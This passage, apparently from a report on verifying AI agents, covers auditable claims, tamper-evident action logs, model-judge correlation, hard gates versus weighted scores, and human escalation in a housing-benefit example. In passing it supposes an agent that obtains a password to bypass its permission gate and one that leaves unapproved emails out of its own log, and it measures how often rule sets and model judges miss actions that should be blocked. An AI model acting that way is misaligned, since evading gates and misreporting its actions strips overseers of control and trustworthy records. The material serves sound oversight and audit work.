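Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, extends the method from single actions to claims about many actions. For a claim to be auditable, whoever makes it must specify in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the rule for reaching a verdict, and the records needed, including who writes them. An auditor must also be able to obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it leaves all of these details unspecified. The table covers six claims that operators often make.

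| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records whose identifiers for the model, tools and controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged." | A match, in both directions, between the log and an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
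| "A person approves every external transmission." | A grant that a user approved, valid at the time, covering each action and its details | What the person understood; legal responsibility |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, applied to the records for the two claims above | Rules that need interpretation |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hashes checked against a copy held by another party, and a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events missing from both records |
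| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" (permissions wider than the task needs). | The exact version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new setting |

On a benchmark that Zhao helped build, a set of rules for detecting over-privilege had an overall F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging everything, the baseline in the last row. That baseline did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources.

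Zhao illustrates the claim about approval with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, each such email needs a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The auditor has the agent's log, the log of the server that issues grants, and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

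For an email labelled tx-19, all three logs agree, so it complied. For tx-31, the agent's log lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to entries in the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. No surviving record shows the required grant, so the auditor can't find that tx-31 complied. The auditor can't find a violation either, because the lost log may have contained the only record of an approved grant. The verdict is therefore undetermined, and the auditor should name the missing record and report its loss as a separate fault.

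The March claim fails anyway because of another email, tx-23. The agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant for that email. One violation refutes a claim about every email, but to support the claim, the auditor would have to match every relevant delivery with a grant and be sure that no email could bypass the gateway. Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never be enough for this. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent an unapproved email and left it out, so any rule that accepted the claim based on that log would sometimes be wrong.

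If missing logs lead to an undetermined verdict, a firm that expects to fail an audit benefits from losing them. Treating every gap in the records as a violation would be unfair to firms that lose data by accident. But a contract can specify in advance who bears the uncertainty. In the insurance scheme described earlier, for example, the user also gets paid if the provider delivers no records.

### Two ways to build the record

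*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that separates the model that plans, the gate that allows or denies actions, the component that carries them out, and the recorder. Only the component that carries out actions has the credentials to change anything, and it must first get a sealed entry from the recorder. A validator then checks that every recorded action was permitted by a valid contract (a statement of what the agent may do), that no recorded effect followed a denial, and that the hashes match and the signatures are valid. If every check passes, the system issues a certificate.

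Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people who run agents on their own computers, where no provider keeps a log, are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what those agents did. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to keep such a record. It checks each submitted action against the agent's permissions and adds permitted actions to a hash tree.

| | Rhodes and Kang | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
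| What a valid record supports | Recorded actions had permission, and denied ones had no recorded effect | An agent reported this action, and the entry is unchanged |
| Added time | About 2.7 ms per run | Under 1.3 ms per action (median) |
| Size | About 1.1 KB for eight events, compressed | 448 bytes to prove that one entry is in a log of 10,000 |
| Main gap | Actions outside the controlled path | False reports, and anyone with full control of the computer |

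The times come from single-machine prototypes and measure different things, so they can't be used to tell which system is faster. Both are negligible compared with the time a language model takes. Storage could be a larger concern for Rhodes and Kang, because their 1.1 KB figure excludes the documents and tool results that the agent read, which can take up ten to a hundred times as much space.

An entry in Rhodes and Kang's log is better evidence of what happened than one in Zhang's PunkGo, because their system controls the component that acts. In Zhang's design, the agent runs a command itself and then reports the result, which PunkGo doesn't verify. PunkGo also doesn't log rejected actions by default, so an auditor wouldn't learn that an agent had tried fifty times to open a forbidden file. On a home computer, the owner usually has full control and could rewrite the log. The owner may trust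 the log, but an opponent in a dispute would have little reason to unless someone else held copies of the hashes.

Rhodes and Kang's guarantee fails if the agent obtains a password that lets it act without going through the gate. They also promise that an auditor can replay a run exactly, which assumes that the same inputs always give the same result. With language models they often don't, as the 80 different outputs from one repeated prompt showed, so the office would probably have to store the model's outputs instead of generating them again. Even a perfect certificate shows only that the agent kept to its contract, and the contract may have allowed something harmful.

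### Duties to keep records and duties to delete them

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. For systems that decide on benefits, this duty applies from 2 December 2027. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them, so a system could comply and still leave an auditor unable to reach a verdict. The minimum retention period, which Zhang gives as six months, may also be too short. If tenants had a year to appeal, the office could lawfully delete the log before the tribunal asked for it, unless another rule required longer retention.

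FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published a report in December 2025 that discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give, and lists auditability as a concern. DLA Piper (2025) quotes FINRA's reminder that existing rules on supervision and recordkeeping can apply to generative AI. FINRA describes the report as a resource for firms, so the binding duties come from those existing rules.

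The GDPR, however, requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and often gives people a right to have their data erased. A full log of the tenant's case would expose her payslips, her new address and her request that her partner not find out to anyone with access to it. A hash chain makes erasure harder, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between logging and data protection but don't resolve it.

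One option is to log only the parameter names of each tool call, as in `send_letter(recipient, address, amount)`. This entry shows which tool the agent used and what kinds of data it passed, but not the values. An auditor could see that the agent didn't pass a date of birth to this tool, but couldn't check whether the address or the amount was right.

Storing commitments preserves more evidence. The office keeps the address and a secret random string in an ordinary database and puts only a hash of the two in the log. If the tenant complains that the letter went to the wrong place, the auditor gets the address and the string from the database, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the log. The office can later delete both from the database without breaking the chain. Kamimura recommends this approach where people have a right to deletion. The approach works well for checking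 whether two values match, but to check that an income was below 1,800 euros, the auditor would need to see the income or a zero-knowledge proof about it.

The office could also encrypt each tenant's data with a separate key, store the encrypted data in the log, and destroy the key when it has to erase the data. The chain stays valid because the hashes cover the encrypted data. Zhang proposes this method for organisations but hasn't built it. The method protects the tenant only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or the decrypted data.

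Both methods destroy evidence along with private information. If the office erases a tenant's file in May and she contests her refusal in June, the hashes show that records existed but not what they contained, so the verdict may be undetermined. Zhang notes that a legal duty to keep logs may override a request for erasure, which would preserve the evidence in some cases.

The conflict is smaller if the office decides beforehand which claims it will have to support. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read them and for how long. To check the 14-day rule, an auditor needs a case number, the list of required documents, the dates the office requested and received each one, and the date of the refusal. The payslips are necessary only for checking the sum, so the office can store them separately and delete them after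 the appeal deadline.

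## Matching verifiers to targets and combining their verdicts

Even with good records, an office must decide who or what should check each claim, and what to do with a letter that passes four checks and fails the fifth. The table compares the five verification targets for a letter granting a tenant 340 euros a month.

| Target | What the verifier examines | Where the evidence is | Strongest verdict | Suitable verifier | Unsuitable verifier | Typical false assurance |
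|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The output, against a standard | The letter, the tenancy agreement and the payslips | Proof, if the claim is formal | A program that recomputes the award | A model judge that sees only the letter | "It passed the tests" |
| Safety | What the output could cause | The recipient's circumstances | A limit on the rate of harm under tested conditions | Varied tests, and a person for flagged letters | A filter for dangerous words | "We have had no incidents" |
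| Policy compliance | The output and the steps before it, against a rule | The records that the rule refers to | Pass or fail, if the rule is objective and the records are true | A policy engine, or a person if the rule needs interpretation | The agent's own report | "Every rule in the system passed" |
| Provenance | The output's history | Signatures, watermarks and logs | Proof that a certain key signed it or a certain model produced it | A signature validator, or a comparison with independent logs | A reader who judges by the style | "It has no AI mark, so a person wrote it" |
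| Legitimacy | The standing of whoever decided, and the procedure | Laws, minutes and appeal records | A binding court ruling | A court, with an auditor to find the records | An opinion survey | "A caseworker signed it" |

Correctness concerns the output itself, safety concerns its consequences, and provenance concerns its history. Legitimacy concerns whether whoever made the decision had the authority to make it. A committee's vote can change that without changing the letter. Compliance can concern any of these, depending on the rule. For example, a ban on insults applies to the text, while the 14-day rule applies to what the office did beforehand.

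A more capable model therefore can't make up for missing evidence. From the text alone, it couldn't tell whether the committee had voted.

### Choosing a verifier

For that reason, access to the evidence comes first. The next question is whether the cause of the producer's error would also mislead the verifier. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because the judge and the writer miss the same errors. An ordinary program can have this problem too. If it recomputes the award from the rent the agent typed in, it checks the arithmetic independently but repeats any misreading of the rent.

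A verifier's error rate is useful only for the target it was measured on. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An average would have hidden this range. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well on visible features, such as whether a model had refused a request about violence, but much less on whether a response was safe or culturally sensitive. When judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, though they can all be wrong even when they agree.

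Running a verifier is often a small part of its total cost. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the commercially relevant figure is the share of output that a person must still inspect. Suppose a caseworker's review of a letter costs 3 euros. A verifier that costs 1 cent per letter to run and refers 30% of letters to the caseworker costs 91 cents per letter in total, while one that costs 10 cents to run and refers 5% costs 25 cents.

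When the office doesn't have time to check everything, it has to choose. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a priority score for assigning scientific claims to particular people to check. The score multiplies the person's competence and independence by the claim's uncertainty, importance and neglect, and by how much the check would add, then divides by the expected cost. Because the factors are multiplied, an expert with no independence scores zero, however competent. The formula is illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether checkers find more errors by following its rankings.

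Zong and Zhang also want every check to include a statement of its depth. Someone who runs a paper's published code can say that the code produces the reported numbers, but not that the finding is true. At the housing office, "I recalculated the award from the figures on file" is a weaker statement than "I compared those figures with the tenancy agreement", and a single tick in a box would not show which check was done.

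A check before the letter goes out can prevent harm but delays the tenant's money. A later check can use more evidence, such as the mailroom's confirmation or a complaint. The office should check beforehand whatever it can't easily undo, and can check much of the rest afterwards by sampling.

Finally, some questions need a verifier whose verdict binds the office. Even if a model predicted a tribunal's rulings with 95% accuracy, the office would have no duty to follow its predictions. *RAILS* (2026), a protocol for settling transactions between AI agents, lets each obligation specify which classes of verifier it requires and how many of each, and people are one of the classes. This is sensible because a contract that only requires "verification" could let a party choose the cheapest check.

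### A weighted score or separate gates

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to add them up. Suppose correctness counts for 0.4, safety and compliance for 0.2 each, and provenance and legitimacy for 0.1 each, and the office sends every letter that scores at least 0.8. A letter that the agent had no authority to send still goes out if it passes every other check, because those checks add up to 0.9.

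Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a "Right-to-Act" protocol that rules this out. Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be the conditions that an action $a$ must meet, each equal to 1 if the action meets it and 0 if not. Then

$$D(a) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } C_i(a) = 1 \text{ for every } i, \\ \text{non-action} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Non-action can mean waiting, asking for more information or passing the case to a person, and it isn't an error. In Lavi's invented example, an online platform's AI system proposes to suspend a user's account. The evidence includes repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known abuse, earlier suspicious activity and a high confidence score, so a weighted sum exceeds the threshold. But nobody has checked whether the user's device was hacked or other users coordinated their reports. A system using the weighted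 sum would suspend the account, but under the protocol it would ask for more information first.

Lavi proves that the two methods aren't equivalent by giving an action that fails one condition but scores well enough on the others to reach the threshold. The paper adds that no choice of weights can fix this unless the score becomes a set of hard constraints. That exception is easy to meet. For example, if five equally weighted checks each return 0 or 1 and the total must be 5, the score blocks any letter that fails a check. The problem is therefore a threshold low enough for an action to pass despite failing a required condition, not the use of addition.

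Users of the protocol must do the harder work of choosing which conditions to require and how to test them, because Lavi doesn't specify either. Lavi's "legitimacy" is also broader than rightful authority, and can include sufficient evidence and reversibility. The conditions have only two values, so an office must also decide how to treat an undetermined verdict. For a required condition, it should count as 0, because otherwise losing the evidence would be a way to pass.

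*Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a security design for AI agents, applies a similar principle. Administrators can add checks by model judges, but these checks can only add restrictions, not lift any that the policy imposes. An attacker who fools the judge therefore still can't do anything the other checks forbid.

An office could still use a score to combine several weak signs that a photo is fake, or to decide which letters a caseworker should read first. It also shouldn't make every preference a gate, since a clumsy sentence doesn't justify withholding someone's rent money.

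### What five gates cost

Every gate also blocks some good letters by mistake. If five gates each wrongly block 5% of good letters, independently of one another, the share that at least one of them blocks is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 22.6\%.$$

Out of 100,000 good letters, about 22,600 would need a second look. At six minutes each, this would take 2,260 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. To wrongly block only 5% of good letters in total, each gate could wrongly block only about 1%. The total also depends on how the mistakes overlap. If each of the five gates wrongly blocks 5%, the total is 5% when they all block the same letters and 25% when no letter is blocked by more than one gate.

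The office's five gates each check a different target, so they don't back each other up. If the authority check misses 10% of unauthorised letters, a perfect check of the sum doesn't reduce that figure. Only another authority check can, and only if it catches letters the first one misses.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested combinations of verifiers on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should have been blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and a model judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two model judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the expanded set caught no additional actions that a panel of three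 judges had missed.

An office should therefore choose a second verifier by what the first one misses rather than by how accurate it is on its own. A different kind of verifier is a good place to start. But simple rules can fail badly outside the area they were written for. On one set of cases, mostly about cloud systems, Yang's original rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. No attacker tried to get around the gates, and Yang's data were too limited to establish that the rules and judges fail independently.

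### One judge for several targets

If one model judge checks the letter against all five targets, its errors on different targets may coincide, even when it has the whole file. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that model judges tend to give similar scores for different qualities even when some are objectively weaker. In people, psychologists call this the halo effect.

Suppose a letter is both dangerous and against the rules. Two independent verifiers that each miss 10% of such defects would both miss in only 1% of cases. A single judge with the same miss rate could miss both defects in up to 10% of cases if it trusts any well-written letter. If the letter has only one defect, correlated errors don't change the chance of catching it, but someone may mistake five passes from one judge for five independent pieces of evidence.

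Asking about one criterion at a time should help reduce the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this method for its main results. Using a human judge instead isn't clearly better. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of two human raters. The measured size of the effect depended heavily on how it was calculated, so its existence is better established than its size.

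Adding judges helps less than one might expect, as the correlations between frontier judges suggested. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included pairs that people disagreed about. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings, but an office still shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as proof.

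### When to ask a person

Sending a letter to a caseworker is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the cost of her time. Let $p$ be the probability that the letter is wrong, $r$ the probability that she would catch the error, $L$ the loss it would cause and $c$ the cost of the review. The office should escalate when

$$p\,r\,L > c.$$

If a review costs 3 euros, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a wrong letter costs 150 euros, escalating a letter saves money on average whenever its chance of containing an error exceeds 2.5%. If a wrong letter costs 1,500 euros, the threshold drops to 0.25%.

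Using a verifier's confidence to choose cases for human review works only if the verifier is more often right when it is more confident. In *The Checking Problem*, reviewers check the lowest-confidence outputs first, using a threshold set on half of the cases and tested on the other half. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web for evidence and flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain.

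Neither method catches confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a model that returns a decision with a probability. It discusses earlier work by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three cheap language models repeated nearly all of this model's most confident errors. Passing uncertain cases to the three models saved money but was barely more accurate than using the best single judge. Caseworkers should therefore also read a random sample of the letters that passed with high confidence.

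Some cases should go to a person regardless of the stated confidence, including those with missing required evidence, a conflict between two gates, or an action that nobody can undo. Escalation works only if someone reviews these cases. One of Yang's judges escalated 47 of the 560 actions that needed blocking to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Switching between the two counting methods reversed five of the study's conclusions. An office where nobody reviews escalated letters should use the 9.8% figure.

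### Provenance or correctness first?

With limited time, an office may have to decide which target to check first, and two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers.

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong et al., 2026) surveys AI-written reports of security flaws in software, many of which describe flaws that don't exist. The open-source project cURL used to pay for valid reports, but by mid-2025 about 20% of submissions were worthless AI text and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026 its founder announced that the payments would end. Ding and colleagues call provenance "the wrong target", because a person can write an equally empty report and an AI-written one that survives testing is useful. Detectors of AI writing also work poorly here, since human experts fill in the same rigid templates. A signature only identifies who submitted the report, so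 the flaw itself still has to be checked.

They also claim that watermarking can damage code by forcing the model to choose a wrong word. This may be true of watermarks that favour a fixed list of words, but the tournament method behind SynthID-Text leaves each word's probability of being chosen unchanged on average.

In *The Verification Crisis*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 21 experts on disinformation and recommended a shift from "Determining Truth" to "Verifying Provenance". They argue that readers need to know where something came from, and that the experts don't want AI to be the arbiter of truth. However, on a scale from 1 to 7, the experts rated the effectiveness of watermarks and C2PA credentials at only 4.2, below media literacy at 4.8 but above technical detection tools at 3.4. These differences are weak evidence because the survey had 21 participants, recruited partly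 through personal contacts.

The two papers mostly address different tasks. A maintainer can run the code to see whether the reported flaw lets an attacker in, and the result is the same whoever wrote the report. Nobody can rerun the event in a video of a politician taking a bribe, so whether the video is evidence at all depends on whether a camera recorded it. Checking the video's provenance is therefore part of checking the claim, but not all of it, because a genuine video can come with a false date.

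A useful test is whether someone could confirm the claim without knowing where it came from. The housing office can confirm the sum in the letter this way, but not a tenant's photo of mould, unless it sends somebody to look at the ceiling.

Some disagreement remains about what to do when checking correctness is too hard or too expensive. Ding and colleagues concede that every automatic check they recommend can miss flaws. Programs that analyse code without running it can miss complex memory errors, and those that try huge numbers of inputs may never reach the relevant part of the code. An attacker could also report an invented flaw that none of these checks can refute. The verdict is then undetermined, and a busy maintainer might reasonably use provenance to set priorities, looking first at reports from people whose earlier reports were valid, as long as nobody treats a good reputation as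 proof.

### Verification as a licence to deploy

The verdicts discussed so far decide what happens to single outputs. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 conference, argues that verification should also decide whether an organisation may use an AI system at all. It rejects the view that nobody should deploy a system in a sensitive field until researchers can explain how it works inside. The paper argues that hospitals let surgeons operate without knowing how their brains work because surgeons are examined and supervised, can be held liable and can lose their licences.

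The licence would cover one use of a model rather than the model in general, because a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. In a field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. *The Checking Problem* describes a model that had 92.7% accuracy across a set of business tasks but scored 31.9% on reconciling accounts.

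To get a licence, a deployment would need six properties:

- a defined area of use
- outputs that someone can check independently
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is accountable
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- conditions fixed in advance for withdrawing the system

If $v_i$ is 1 when property $i$ is present and well documented and 0 when it isn't, the result is

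$$\text{VC}_{\min} = \min_i v_i.$$

This applies the same principle as Right-to-Act to a whole system. A housing agent with excellent accuracy but no appeal route would score zero.

If a low rating counts as a zero, a deployment that only met its field's existing rules would get no licence under this rule in any of the five fields the paper rates. Each field has at least one rating of "low": medicine and credit on monitoring, employment on withdrawal, autonomous systems on appeals, and criminal justice on four of the six properties. In medicine, one review found plans for a prospective study after release in only 9% of the documents for approved AI devices. Refusing these licences may be right, but it would be a large change, and regulators would have to decide what happens to systems already in use.

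The comparison with surgeons also has limits. Two surgeons rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but thousands of copies of one model can, and an update can change them all at once. A surgeon's exam results are better evidence because surgeons seldom hide their abilities or aims. Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives therefore applies to the licence. The paper accepts that looking inside a model may be necessary where nothing else is reliable, but not that it is sufficient. It cites a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internals and how well the model's behaviour reflected them.

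On balance, the paper is right that an explanation of the model can't replace monitoring or an appeal, but someone would have to enforce its proposal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if firms don't pay for failures they didn't check for, their spending on verification falls towards the minimum. A voluntary licence would probably attract mainly the firms that already check their systems.

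### One letter through the whole sequence

Suppose the housing committee has now voted to let the agent grant benefit, but not refuse it. The agent drafts a new letter to the tenant, awarding her 340 euros a month from 1 May and citing the tax office's record for her income. The office requires the letter to pass on all five targets. It starts with checks that take little effort and could make the others pointless if the letter fails.

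An auditor has already read the minutes of the vote, so the software only has to confirm that this letter is a grant and that the delegation is still in force. It reports "no defect found in the delegation". The policy engine then confirms that the latest payslip is five weeks old, within the two-month limit. To check correctness, a caseworker enters the rent of 586 euros from the tenancy agreement rather than the agent's notes, and a program applies the benefit formula and gets 340 euros.

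The provenance verdict is undetermined. A storage fault destroyed that morning's retrieval log, so nobody can tell whether the agent opened the tax record or copied the figure from the application form. The letter therefore has to wait, whereas under the weighted score described earlier it would go out with 0.9 points even if provenance contributed no points.

The caseworker checks that the tenant's consent still covers a query and asks the tax office again. The record contains the same income. This confirms the figure, but not what the agent read that morning, so the verdict on the first draft stays undetermined. She changes the letter to cite her own query, which the log does contain. The new statement passes, and because the text has changed, the software repeats the other checks on the new version.

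The safety screen then flags the letter because it names the tenant's new flat and her application form includes a note. The caseworker reads in the note that the tenant's partner opens her post and must not find out that she is leaving. Posting the letter to the address on the form would be dangerous, so it fails the safety check. But the office's rules require letters to go to that address, so sending it elsewhere would fail the compliance check. Weighting the two verdicts cannot settle this, and the caseworker has no power to waive the rule.

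She takes the case to the manager, who does have that power. The manager approves an exception and records the reason, and the tenant collects the letter at her next appointment. The file contains the failed and undetermined verdicts on the earlier versions along with the final passes, so a tribunal could see why the office changed the letter and who allowed the exception.
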